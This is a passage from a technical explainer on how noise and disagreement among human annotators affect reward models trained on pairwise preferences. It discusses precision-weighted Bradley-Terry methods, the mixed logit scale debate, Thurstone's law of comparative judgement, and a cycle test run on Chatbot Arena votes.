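
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they settle. Then centre the rewards at zero, rescale them to a standard spread, adjust the precisions to compensate, and return to step 2. Stop when the average log-likelihood improves by less than 0.000001.

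(The algorithm as printed in the paper updates precisions before rewards. From rewards of zero that would leave all the precisions at zero too, so the first round has to start with the rewards.)

In step 4, the sum of d adds the gaps for pairs a worker judged correctly and subtracts the gaps for pairs they got wrong. If a worker judges ten pairs, each with a gap of 1, and gets eight right, the sum is 8 − 2 = 6. With κ at 1/4, the first estimate is 6 / (2 × 2.5) = 1.2. Repeatedly recomputing κ raises the estimate to 1.34, then 1.37, and it approaches ln(8/2) = 1.39, the log odds of a correct answer. In practice, BoRaEM also uses a prior that favors precisions near zero, which lowers this worker's estimate to 0.90. Ten answers are weak evidence, and the prior has less effect as a worker answers more questions.

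Shejole and colleagues prove that each round increases the likelihood and that, under some conditions, steps 3 and 4 end close to the best solution for that round. Their experiments are far from meeting those conditions. The proof assumes rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, where even a worker with a precision of 1 would pick the better item at most 55% of the time. It also requires the number of comparisons to grow in proportion to the number of workers times the number of items. That product is 37 million for their larger dataset, which has about 250,000 comparisons. The main evidence for BoRaEM is therefore how well it performs in experiments.

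### What the experiments found

The larger dataset contains judgements by 4,091 crowdworkers about which of two people in photographs is older. The smaller has 11,763 judgements by 624 workers about which of two passages is harder to read. Shejole and colleagues had the people's real ages and the passages' official reading levels, so they could count how many pairs of items each method put in the right order.

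| Method | How it describes unreliable workers | Ages | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Doesn't | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | Flip rate | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Jin and colleagues, logistic | Precision | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| Jin and colleagues, normal | Precision | 79.17% | 69.30% |
| BoRaEM | Precision | 79.21% | 69.59% |

For the age comparisons, knowing who gave each answer improves results by 0.2 percentage points. That dataset already excluded workers who failed on pairs with large age differences, which probably left little to correct. For reading difficulty the gain is 1.3 to 2 points, and Crowd-BT's flip rates do slightly better than precisions. These results don't show which kind of mistake crowdworkers usually make. BoRaEM's clearest advantage on the age comparisons is speed. It takes 7 seconds, compared with 83 for the logistic model of Jin and colleagues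 and 138 for Crowd-BT.

The methods' results diverged when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, who made up as much as 44% of the annotators. Some spammers answered at random, some always picked the same side of the screen, and some gave reversed answers. Bradley-Terry lost much of its accuracy, while BoRaEM and the two models of Jin and colleagues held up best.

They also ran simulations with precisions spread evenly between −1 and 1. Bradley-Terry did badly throughout these because the hostile workers cancel out the honest ones, making the expected pooled rate 50% for every pair. In simulations without hostile workers, plain Bradley-Terry beat BoRaEM and Crowd-BT when data were scarce. In one of these, 500 workers made 2,000 comparisons, or four each, which reveal very little about any worker's precision. Ignoring differences between annotators biases the weights, but estimating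 a precision for each one adds error, and with so few answers that error is worse than the bias.

Hosseini and colleagues tested whether better reward estimates lead to better behaviour. They trained simulated robots on comparisons from simulated annotators, usually three reliable and one hostile, with ten runs per method. Their baselines were PEBBLE, which treats all annotators alike; RIME, which looks for individual comparisons that seem wrong; and MCP, which blends comparisons to reduce the effect of bad labels. They also trained robots on the true reward to show the best attainable result.

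In a task of sweeping an object into a hole, their method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% with the true reward. RIME succeeded about half as often as their method, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. In a running task, their method scored about 800, and RIME, the best baseline, scored at most 570. The margins shrank when the fourth annotator answered at random instead of being hostile. As the preprint acknowledges, RIME and MCP were not designed for an annotator who is consistently wrong, so the hostile condition is a hard test for them.

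A consistently hostile annotator can be more useful than a random one, because the method can reverse the hostile labels. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable annotators, two random ones and one hostile one produced an average score of 533. When a third random annotator replaced the hostile one, the average was 263. The hostile annotator helped in three of the four matched mixtures at small budgets, but each mixture had only five runs.

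The preprint also compares precisions with flip rates. On the walking task, a version that learned flip rates reached about 850 and later fell to 700, while the version with precisions held at about 950. This is little evidence about which model describes people better, because all the simulated annotators had precisions of 1, 0 or −1, which flip rates of 0%, 50% and 100% reproduce exactly. Both versions could represent the annotators perfectly, so the difference must come from how well each one trains.

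### Does removing inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Precision estimates assume that noisy and careful annotators would agree if nobody made mistakes. If so, giving noisy annotators less influence should make the results clearer without systematically favouring one side. A finding in the 2026 position paper by Ghafouri and colleagues seems to contradict this, because removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. However, those raters scored single prompts from 0 to 100 rather than making comparisons.

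Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts in PluriHarms into themes such as self-harm and privacy. They measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, and divided that by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores averaging 13 points higher than the other half. The abstract presents this difference as the shift caused by filtering raters, but if the halves are equally large, dropping one moves the overall mean by only half the difference, or about 6.6 points.

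To see whether verdicts would change, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most scores were above 50. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half of the raters instead of from everyone, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The appendix gives these counts but not the headline figure of 18.6%. The counts add up to 28, which would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the headline figure may combine both filters. If so, removing inconsistent raters changed about 11% of the labels. Drawing from a randomly chosen half of the raters would show how many verdicts change just because the pool is smaller.

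The larger problem is that the measure can count real differences between prompts as inconsistency in the rater. A theme can contain both a request for self-harm methods and a question about which household objects to keep away from someone at risk. A rater who scores the request at 95 and the question at 10 will look inconsistent, while one who scores both at 95 will look consistent. The first rater is also more permissive, so the measure could produce some of the link between inconsistency and leniency even if nobody's ratings were noisy. Having people rate the same prompts twice would separate this effect from noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters by this measure improves a reward model.

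Their data also give a reason to doubt that unreliability depends mainly on the person. In a regression on the inconsistency scores, the harm theme predicted the scores better than the rater's identity did, with a variance of 0.036 between themes and 0.008 between raters. This may be because some themes contain a wider range of prompts than others, but a single precision per annotator cannot capture differences between themes, whatever their cause.

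## Annotators who differ in both values and noise

Ann's log odds of choosing the option with an extra unit of accuracy are 2, and Ben's are 0.5. This makes Ann four times as precise as Ben only if they share the same values. If their values can differ, they may be equally precise, and accuracy may matter four times as much to Ann as to Ben.

Adding a second attribute only partly separates values from noise. If one unit of brevity produces log odds of 1 for Ann and 0.25 for Ben, they could still differ in either values or precision. If Ben's log odds for brevity are instead 1, precision alone can't explain the difference, because Ben would give up two units of accuracy for one of brevity and Ann would give up only half a unit. Their values must differ, but we still can't tell from their choices which of them is more precise.

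The same ambiguity applies to a whole population. If some people care more about everything, the population makes the same choices as one in which those people are less noisy instead.

### The dispute over taste and precision

Economists who study choices between products or travel routes have argued about this. They often use mixed logit, a model in which weights vary from person to person and the researcher estimates their distribution. As Hess and Rose recount, Louviere and various colleagues began to question the usual interpretation of these models in 1999. A noisier person's fitted weights are all smaller, so some of the apparent differences in taste could be differences in precision. In 2010, Fiebig, Keane, Louviere and Wasi suggested that precision might account for most of the differences in fitted weights. They also helped to develop a model that multiplies each person's weights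 by a random precision, and other researchers then claimed to have estimated variation in taste and variation in precision separately.

Hess and Rose agree that people differ in precision but deny that such a model can measure the difference. Choices depend only on each person's precision multiplied by that person's weights, so mixed logit estimates how these products vary across people. Precision scales all of a person's products together, so differences in precision make the products correlated. A mixed logit that lets all the weights vary and correlate therefore already allows for differences in precision. Adding a separate random precision just gives another distribution of products. The fit stays the same if the original model could produce that distribution; otherwise, it may improve simply because the new distribution has a more suitable shape.

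In the example, 2,197 people in Denmark made 17,020 choices, each between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

| How people differ in the model | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2 | −11,378.7 |
| Precision only | 3 | −10,257.3 |
| Weights (normal, correlated) | 5 | −9,654.0 |
| Weights (normal, correlated) and precision | 6 | −9,347.3 |
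| Weights (lognormal, correlated) | 5 | −9,326.7 |
| Weights (lognormal, uncorrelated) and precision | 5 | −9,326.5 |
| Weights (lognormal, correlated) and precision | 6 | −9,323.9 |

With normal weights, adding a random precision improves the log-likelihood by 307, a very large gain for one parameter. According to Hess and Rose, earlier researchers would have taken this as evidence that precision varies. But a normal distribution is a poor choice here, since it implies that some people prefer slower or more expensive routes, and multiplying it by a lognormal precision gives it a more flexible shape. Lognormal weights always have the right sign, and multiplying them by a lognormal precision leaves them lognormal. Adding a random precision then can't change the shape, and the gain falls to 3, which Hess and Rose attribute to simulation error.

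Two of the lognormal models have five parameters each and fit equally well, so we can't tell from the choices which is better. Precision doesn't vary in one model, but it accounts for about 95% of the variance in the logarithm of the fitted time weight in the other.

The wrong description can also distort the ratio between weights. When Hess and Rose assumed that people differ only in precision, they estimated the value of travel time at 9 kroner an hour, compared with 38 when they assumed no differences between people.

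### Why a correlation doesn't settle it

Differences in precision are only one reason a person's fitted weights might all be large or all be small. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, give the example of rebates and cheap loans for energy-efficient appliances. Some people respond strongly to both incentives, which makes the two weights positively correlated. People who dislike borrowing tend to want rebates instead, which lowers the correlation, while differences in precision raise it. An estimated correlation of 0.3 would combine all three effects, so the researcher couldn't tell how much of it comes from precision.

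The models with a random precision usually make this harder to see. With eight attributes there are 28 correlations between weights, but these models typically have one parameter for all of them. That parameter captures as much of the correlation as it can, whatever the cause. Even when researchers also let the weights correlate freely, only the assumed shapes of the distributions separate variation in precision from variation in the weights. Hess and Train point out that if precision is lognormal and the weights are normal, the "precision" estimate will include any variation that looks more lognormal than normal.

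Hess and Rose allow that values and noise can sometimes be separated. Researchers can tie precision to something they have observed, such as a characteristic of the person or the difficulty of the task. They can also add a second kind of measurement, such as survey questions about how engaged each person was, and let the same precision affect both measurements. A reward that isn't linear in the weights can also separate values from noise, but researchers rarely use one, and the separation then depends on the assumed formula.

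Annotators' observed characteristics give limited help in separating noise from values. If annotators who work quickly have smaller fitted weights, they may be careless, or they may care less about the answers. Hess and Train note that when precision also has a random part, the estimated effect of a characteristic on precision includes any other variation in weights associated with that characteristic.

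### What researchers can still compare

With enough answers from each person, researchers can compare weight ratios between people, because precision cancels out of each ratio. For example, they can find out what share of annotators would give up two units of brevity for one of accuracy. But the answers can't establish whether accuracy matters more to Ann than to Ben in absolute terms.

Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, a preprint, discusses models that estimate one kind of ratio, willingness to pay, directly. For a journey, the reward takes this form:

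reward = cost weight × (cost + value of time × travel time)

The cost weight is negative. Multiplying the whole expression by anything, including precision, leaves the value of time unchanged. When the weights don't vary randomly between people, this is the usual model in different notation, with the same fit and estimates.

When weights do vary randomly, researchers often assume for simplicity that they vary independently. Hess shows that this assumption has different consequences in the two notations. If the cost weight and the value of time are independent, people who are more sensitive to cost also tend to be more sensitive to time, as if they were more precise. If the cost and time weights are independent, people who are more sensitive to cost tend to put a lower value on their time. So one version may fit better only because its assumption about correlation is closer to the truth. If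 all the weights are lognormal and the researcher estimates every correlation, the two versions are again the same model.

Even when we know how much people are willing to pay, we may not know why they differ. Suppose richer travellers would pay twice as much to save an hour. Money may matter half as much to them, or time may matter twice as much. If everyone is equally noisy, their choices can show which explanation is right, because doubling the weight on time makes choices more consistent overall, while halving the weight on cost makes them less consistent. But as Hess notes, choices can't separate the two explanations if noise can also vary with income.

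### Comparing groups

In 1999 the sociologist Paul Allison warned that the same problem affects comparisons between groups. His example, discussed in Tutz's *Modelling Heterogeneity* (2019), was the promotion of assistant professors. Each published article raised the log odds of promotion about twice as much for men as for women. Universities may have rewarded men more for the same work. The same result would also appear if articles counted equally but factors missing from the data, which act as noise, had more effect on women's promotions.

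Tutz describes such differences with a factor that multiplies all of a group's weights. The data can determine this factor if there are several attributes and at least one underlying weight is the same in both groups, but not if there is only one attribute. To find such a weight, he fits a model without the factor and tests whether each fitted weight differs between the groups. He then treats a weight as equal if it shows no significant difference.

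This step is doubtful because the test compares products of precision and weight. If the groups differ in precision, equal products imply unequal weights. In one of his examples, a survey on whether sport is important in life, the first model gives age almost the same effect for men (−0.029) and women (−0.030). His final model makes every effect, including that of age, 1.6 times as strong for men. The final model is simpler and fits the data slightly better for its size, but its estimate of 1.6 depends on assuming that men and women have the same underlying weights.

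Tutz also questions whether the factor has to describe noise. A group with a large factor makes clear-cut choices, and a group with a factor near zero chooses almost at random. He suggests calling this property the distinctness of a group's responses. In Allison's example, the promotion committees might have had firmer opinions about men than about women, which would produce the same numbers as greater noise for women. Tutz and Mauerer (2020), in *Heterogeneity in General Multinomial Choice Models*, apply the same interpretation to choices among more than two options.

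On this reading, the factor describes how people choose without explaining why. That is enough to predict their choices, and Tutz cites Kuha and Mills, who argue that the problem largely disappears for researchers who care only about the observed outcomes. Developers who want to combine several people's preferences need more than this, because they also have to decide how much each person's preferences should count.

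### Steady annotators have more influence

Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about two answers, X and Y, and each of them labels the pair many times.

| | Preference | Precision | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | X by 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Ben | Y by 2 | 0.5 | 27% |
| Together | Y by 1 in total | – | 61% |

X wins 61% of the pooled choices, so a reward model trained on them will score X higher, even though Y has the higher total value. If both annotators had a precision of 1, X would win 43% of the time.

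One objection is that the total makes no sense, because it treats one unit of value for Ann as equal to one unit for Ben, and their choices can't establish that. They would choose the same way if both had a precision of 1, Ann preferred X by 3, and Ben preferred Y by 1. The total would then favour X by 2. To add up values, somebody has to choose a common unit. Money is one candidate, but it would give extra influence to people who don't mind spending it.

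The objection doesn't remove the problem of unequal influence, however. If Ann and Ben each cast one vote for the answer they preferred, they would tie, but X wins the pooled choices because Ann is more consistent. In a large population of people like Ann and people like Ben, X would keep winning until Ben's side made up 66% of the annotators. Anyone who thinks annotators should count equally has a reason to object to this without comparing how strongly the annotators feel, though someone who takes Ann's consistency as a sign of strong feeling might be happy with it.

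### What anonymous labels leave open

Many datasets don't record who gave each label. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a preprint by Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), proves that such labels can't generally reveal which answer has the higher average value, even with unlimited labels and equally noisy annotators. Suppose every annotator has a precision of 1. In one population, half the annotators prefer X by 3 and half prefer Y by 1, so the average favours X by 1. In another, 69% prefer X by 2 and 31% prefer Y by 6, so the average favours Y by about 0.5. X wins 61% of the choices in both populations.

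A reward model trained on pooled labels ranks answers by how often each beats the alternatives in the dataset, a rule called the Borda count. Shirali and colleagues show that this ranking can change with the noise level. Their example has two equally large groups of annotators and three answers that appear equally often in the comparisons.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to one group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
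| Value to the other group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average value | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Win rate at precision 1 | 54% | 51% | 45% |
| Win rate at precision 0.5 | 52% | 53% | 45% |

Making everybody noisier moves answer B into first place, though nobody's values have changed. Comparing some answers more often than others can also change the ranking. Shirali and colleagues estimated the values that political groups placed on the answers to 1,519 Pew survey questions, and found that this could happen for 20% of the questions.

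Sometimes no reward can match the pooled choices. In an example from *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, the annotators as a whole choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each time by two to one. Three equally large groups with almost no noise would produce these choices if they ranked the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The reward gaps around the loop must add up to zero, but the log odds they would have to match add up to 3 × ln 2 ≈ 2.08. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting reward gives every answer the same score. It predicts 50% for every pair, as if the annotators were choosing at random, although each of them follows a ranking with almost no noise.

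The preprint also shows that a more detailed reward model doesn't necessarily avoid this. It can distinguish more answers, which improves the fit, but there may then be more loops of this kind.

### Disagreement that isn't random error

Developers who treat all disagreement as noise can lose real differences of opinion. *Diverging Preferences*, by Michael Zhang and colleagues, examined why annotators disagree in preference datasets. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026), it found that the cause is often an unclear task, the style of the answers, or a refusal to answer, rather than annotation error. People can reasonably disagree about whether an assistant should have refused a request, or about how long an answer should be when the request doesn't specify. *Diverging Preferences* also found, according to Shirali and colleagues, that Bradley-Terry reward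 models fail to distinguish answers that everybody prefers from answers that only a majority prefers.

Annotators who have a good reason to disagree may still change their answers if asked again. Saravanan and colleagues show in a workshop paper that anonymous forced choices can't reveal whether each annotator is consistent. If X and Y each win half the time, every annotator may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer X and half Y, or everyone might have called it a tie if the form had allowed that.

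Asking the same annotators again separates the firm split from random choice. If two labels from different people differ more often than two labels from the same person, some of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. In a large population with equal numbers of people like Ann and people like Ben, two people's labels for X and Y would differ 48% of the time, and one person's two labels would differ 24% of the time. This comparison assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent, so it fails if people remember their earlier choices.

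Differences in precision alone can produce lasting disagreement in this sense, even between people with the same values. Suppose Ann and Ben both preferred X by 1 and kept their precisions of 3 and 0.5. Ann would choose X 95% of the time and Ben 62%. In a population of people like them, two people's labels would differ 33% of the time, but two labels from the same person would differ only 28% of the time.

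Knowing which labels come from the same person also helps estimate average value. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same annotator to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, and they use that estimate to correct the language model's training. The correction is approximate and assumes everyone has the same precision. If precision differs, the method will count some of that difference as variation in values.

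They also consider a dataset in which every group labels every pair. If all the groups are equally large and have a precision of 1, the unanimous votes are enough to find the average:

log odds that a unanimous vote is for X = sum of all the groups' reward gaps

The formula holds because the chance of a unanimous vote is the product of the groups' separate chances, and multiplying odds adds log odds. In a test with three simulated groups that preferred long, short or medium-length texts, training on unanimous votes raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, the method discards every split vote. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, developers must do this if they want to train the language model directly on the votes and be sure of reaching the right result with enough data.

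When Ann and Ben differ in precision, each person's gap in the sum is multiplied by their precision, giving 3 × 1 for Ann and 0.5 × (−2) for Ben. The total is 2, so 88% of their unanimous votes would be for X. Even with complete records of who chose what, the method would still favour X, because it treats Ann's consistency as strength of preference.

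## Noise that differs from one comparison to the next

Ann's precision of 3 and Ben's of 0.5 applied to everything they judged, but a person can be reliable in one comparison and close to guessing in the next, like the annotator who spotted typos more easily than unsound medical advice. Comparison-specific noise is noise whose spread depends on which options the person is comparing. The spread may depend on a single item, if one answer is so technical that every comparison with it is hard. It may depend on the prompt, if poems are harder to judge than arithmetic. Or it may depend on the pair, if two answers are each easy to compare with a third but hard to compare with each other.

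### Thurstone's general law

Thurstone allowed for this kind of noise in 1927. In his general law, each item has its own spread, and the errors of two items in the same judgement can be correlated:

chance of choosing A = Φ(reward gap / spread of the difference)

spread of the difference = √(spread of A² + spread of B² − 2 × correlation × spread of A × spread of B)

He gave the example of an observer in a generous mood, who sees more excellence than usual in both handwriting specimens. The two errors are then positively correlated and partly cancel, which makes the choice less noisy. If a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, the correlation is negative and the choice gets noisier. For complex specimens such as handwriting and children's drawings, he thought it safe to set the correlation to zero.

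Unequal spreads can make different gaps look the same. In Thurstone's example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), specimen B is better than A by 1, and C is better than B by 1.5. The spreads are 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 2.25 for C. Observers choose B over A and C over B 71% of the time each, so a researcher who assumes equal spreads will conclude that the two gaps are equal.

Comparing C with A directly could reveal the mistake, but only with many answers. A researcher who assumes equal spreads would predict that C wins 86.6% of the time, and the true rate is 84.5%. Even if the researcher knew the other two rates exactly, it would take more than 1,100 answers for that difference to reach two standard errors. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* later gave a method for estimating each item's spread and a criterion for deciding whether to assume equal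 ones.

### Counting the unknowns

If people compare every pair among n items, the researcher observes n(n − 1)/2 choice rates. Five items give ten rates.

| What the noise depends on | Unknowns | Number for five items |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (shared noise) | n − 1 values | 4 |
| The item, with one correlation for all pairs | n − 1 values, n − 1 spreads, one correlation | 9 |
| The pair | n − 1 values and n(n − 1)/2 precisions, minus one for the choice of unit | 13 |

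Thurstone compared the number of unknowns in his own law with the number of choice rates available to estimate them. He found that the law needs at least five specimens when all pairs share one correlation, or four if that correlation is zero. If every pair can have its own correlation, the problem has no solution, because each new choice rate brings a new unknown.

Having more choice rates than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Suppose an annotator's noise depends on the prompt, and the annotator compares every pair among five answers to each of ten prompts. That gives 100 choice rates for 49 unknowns: 40 values and nine precisions, with the tenth precision setting the unit. But because the annotator never compares answers to different prompts, doubling the precision for one prompt and halving the values of its answers changes none of the rates, so the rates can't determine the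 nine precisions.

Shared value weights can link the two prompts, as they did the annotators, provided that accuracy matters equally on both. Accuracy probably matters more for a tax question than for a limerick.

### The trip to Paris

A well-known thought experiment in the choice literature uses three holidays to test the assumption of shared noise. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose a trip to Paris or one to Rome. The third option is the same Paris trip plus a small bonus, say €10. When offered the two Paris trips, the person takes the one with the bonus 99% of the time.

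Under shared noise, a rate of 99% means the bonus adds 4.6 to the value of the trip. Paris and Rome have equal value, so the person would also choose Paris plus €10 over Rome 99% of the time. Hardly anyone would expect €10 to settle a choice between two cities, and a rate just above 50% is far more plausible.

Thurstone's correlation explains the difference. Whatever the person is unsure about in Paris, such as the weather or the crowds, affects both Paris trips equally. Suppose the error for each trip has a spread of 1 and the bonus is worth 0.05. If the errors for the two Paris trips have a correlation of 0.9998, the spread of their difference is 0.02, and the person chooses the trip with the bonus 99% of the time. The errors for Paris and Rome are independent, so the spread of their difference is 1.41, and the bonus raises the rate from 50% to 51%.

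If the errors are independent, the noise has to depend on the pair being compared, because giving each trip its own spread is not enough. Separate spreads could explain the choices among these three options if the person were very sure about Paris and unsure about Rome. But the person would also take Rome plus €10 over plain Rome, so they would have to be just as sure about Rome, and then €10 would decide between the cities again.

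### What makes a comparison hard

Similarity makes the choice between the two Paris trips easy, because everything except the bonus cancels out. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint about training simulated robots, expect similarity to have the opposite effect. Someone comparing two nearly identical clips of a robot may well answer wrongly, particularly if the clips differ only in the position of a barely visible ball. Both can be true because similarity helps when the remaining difference is easy to see. Similar clips also tend to be close in value, and people make more mistakes on close calls even when the noise is the same for every comparison.

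Long or complicated answers are another likely cause. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) cite research suggesting that longer answers demand more mental effort from annotators and that text that a language model predicts poorly is often hard for people to follow.

Xing starts from the cost of noticing a difference. In the economic theory behind his model, people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the effort of gathering information, and precision is one divided by the cost of that information. Fluency and length are cheap to check. A misleading claim in a fluent answer may take an hour to find, so an annotator may split evenly between a good answer and a subtly harmful one. A Bradley-Terry model treats that even split as evidence that the answers are equally good. (The theory describes choices given the facts of a particular case, and Xing uses it to motivate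 a formula for choice rates without claiming to derive the formula from it.)

Fatigue also makes a person's precision vary between comparisons, but its effect depends more on when they judge a pair than on what the pair contains.

### The annotator with two precisions

The annotator with weights of 2 for accuracy and 1 for brevity can see at a glance which answer is shorter but has to work to find out which is more accurate. Suppose they judge accuracy with a precision of 0.4 and brevity with a precision of 1. If each comparison varies only one attribute, the log odds are:

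accuracy: 0.4 × 2 = 0.8

brevity: 1 × 1 = 1

The annotator picks the more accurate answer 69% of the time and the briefer one 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model fits these rates exactly with weights of 0.8 and 1, so brevity seems to matter more than accuracy, though it actually matters half as much. More comparisons of the same two kinds would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

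The researcher can check the fitted weights with a comparison that involves a trade-off between accuracy and brevity. Suppose answer Q is one unit more accurate than an ordinary answer P, and R is one unit briefer than P. The fitted weights predict that the annotator will choose R over Q 55% of the time. But Q is actually better by 1, and if the annotator judges this pair with a precision of 0.4, they will choose Q 60% of the time.

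Including the trade-off in the data doesn't repair the estimate. If the researcher asks all three questions equally often, the fitted weights become 1.01 for accuracy and 0.79 for brevity, so accuracy now seems to matter more, though still not twice as much. The weights changed only because the mix of questions did, since the annotator is the same.

An annotator who registers only 40% of every accuracy difference, and judges what they register with a precision of 1, behaves in every comparison like someone whose weights really are 0.8 and 1. A trade-off would not reveal this. Their log odds for Q over R are 0.4 × 2 − 1 = −0.2, so they choose R 55% of the time, as the fitted weights predict.

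### The cycle test

Xing's preprint gives a general test of whether any set of scores can reproduce a set of choice rates under the Bradley-Terry model. Log odds must add up to zero around every loop of comparisons:

log odds of A over B + log odds of B over C + log odds of C over A = 0

If the log odds are differences between scores, they add up to zero around any loop of comparisons, because each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Conversely, if the log odds add up to zero around every loop, we can find scores that fit all the comparisons. We can give one answer a score of zero and score every other answer by adding up the log odds along a chain of comparisons that leads to it. Every chain to the same answer gives the same score, because the loops add up to zero.

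For the annotator with two precisions, the sum around the loop from Q to P to R and back is 0.8 − 1 − 0.4 = −0.6. This isn't zero, so no scores fit. For the annotator who registers only part of each accuracy difference, the sum is 0.8 − 1 + 0.2 = 0. In the trip example, the sum is about 4.5.

A set of choices can therefore pass the test even though the scores don't match the person's values. Choices made under shared noise can also fail it slightly, because the test assumes a logistic curve. With shared normal noise, a person might choose A over B 69% of the time, B over C 69% and A over C 84%. The log odds around that loop add up to −0.05.

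The test needs loops, and ordinary RLHF data has few of them, since each answer typically appears in only one comparison.

### Every majority right, and the wrong answer first

Xing also shows what happens when developers fit a Bradley-Terry model to choices that fail the test. Answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. The table uses the least noisy case for which Xing reports the result.

| Comparison | Reward gap | Precision | Log odds | Actual rate | Rate predicted by the fit |
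|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The better answer wins every comparison, but the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first. Something like this could happen if A is correct but highly technical, while B and C are in plain language and C is obviously wrong.

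This happens because the Bradley-Terry fit matches each answer's average win rate when all pairs are equally common. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A but 88% against C, an average of 64%. This is the Borda count again, but here the reversal comes from a single person with consistent values, not from disagreement between groups.

Xing derives the result for very noisy choices, where the logistic curve is almost straight. If the log odds are e, e and 5e for a small number e, with C's score fixed at zero, the fit has to satisfy

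2 × score of A − score of B = 2e

2 × score of B − score of A = 4e

which gives A a score of 8e/3 and B a score of 10e/3. The ranking also depends on how often each pair appears. With the rates in the table, A would come first if the comparison between A and B were more than about 1.4 times as common as each of the others.

### The same choices from different values

Perhaps a better model could estimate each pair's precision and correct for it. Xing proves that choices alone can't support this, however many there are. Take any values that put the answers in the same order as the majorities, and set

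precision for the pair = log odds / reward gap

The new values and precisions then predict exactly the same choices as the old ones. Each row of this table reproduces the rates in the previous example.

| Values of A, B and C | Precision, A and B | Precision, A and C | Precision, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 0.044 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 3, 2.9, 0 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

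A may be slightly better than B or ten times as far above C as B is. The choices determine only the order, which methods that use only the majorities can also recover. Even the order can't be recovered if each pair can also have its own lean towards one of the answers, because a lean can make up any difference between the actual and predicted log odds. For example, values of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, which reverse the ranking, would fit the choices between A and B with a precision of 1 and a lean of 1.4 towards A.

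The proof allows each pair to have any precision. A researcher can instead assume that precision depends on a few measured features, such as answer length, which reduces the number of unknowns. The estimated values then depend on whether those features explain the noise. Another solution is to collect additional measurements, such as response times.

### The test on Chatbot Arena

Xing ran the cycle test on public data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two language models gave the better answer. The dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties, kept the pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, and took the largest connected group, which contained 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. These pairs form 43 independent loops.

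Even if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the log odds around a loop will not add up to exactly zero in a finite sample. Xing therefore fitted the model, used it to simulate 2,000 sets of votes, and measured the share of the variation in log odds that no scores could explain. This cyclic share averaged 2.5% across the simulations and exceeded 3.5% in one in twenty. In the real votes it was 4.2%, and a share that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

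So a single score per model fits the votes closely, but not perfectly. After a rough correction for sampling noise, the best-fitting scores lose about 0.0013 bits per vote, roughly the loss from predicting 50% for a pair whose true rate is 52%. In the three-answer example above, the loss is about 0.06 bits, more than forty times as large. The small misfit in the Arena votes could change the order of two nearly tied models, but there is no sign of reversals as strong as in that example.

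The result also depends on how Xing treats ties, which made up 31% of the original votes. Counting them as half a win for each side weakens the evidence (p = 0.06), and the result is no longer significant when the analysis also includes pairs with fewer votes.

Uneven attention would explain the excess, but so would pooling votes from many people and prompts. For example, one model may be better at code and another at conversation. Even when everyone has the same values and follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, pooling can make the log odds around a loop add up to something other than zero. In the earlier example of careful and noisy annotators, the pooled log odds were 1.11 for a gap of 1 and 1.79 for a gap of 2, so a loop with two steps of 1 and one step back of 2 adds up to 1.11 + 1.11 − 1.79 = 0.43. Xing acknowledges that pooling could produce the pattern. To find comparison-specific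 noise within a person, researchers would need enough votes from that person on each pair.

### Repeated questions and risky choices

Asking people the same questions again shows how consistent they are on each pair. The economics working paper *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites studies going back to 1969 in which people often answered repeated questions differently. In one, Hey and Orme (1994) asked people 100 pairwise questions on two occasions.

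Consistency varies between pairs. If all participants were alike, the lowest and highest rates of changed answers in the kidney study, 6% and 20%, would correspond to log odds of 2.8 and 1.4. The less consistent pair could have half the reward gap of the other, or half the precision. Repeating the question more often wouldn't show which, but the researcher could fit value weights to the other pairs and check whether they predict a smaller gap. The same ambiguity applies to the annotators who agreed with themselves more after saying "much better" than after saying "slightly better", since noise that is the same for every pair also predicts more consistency at larger gaps.

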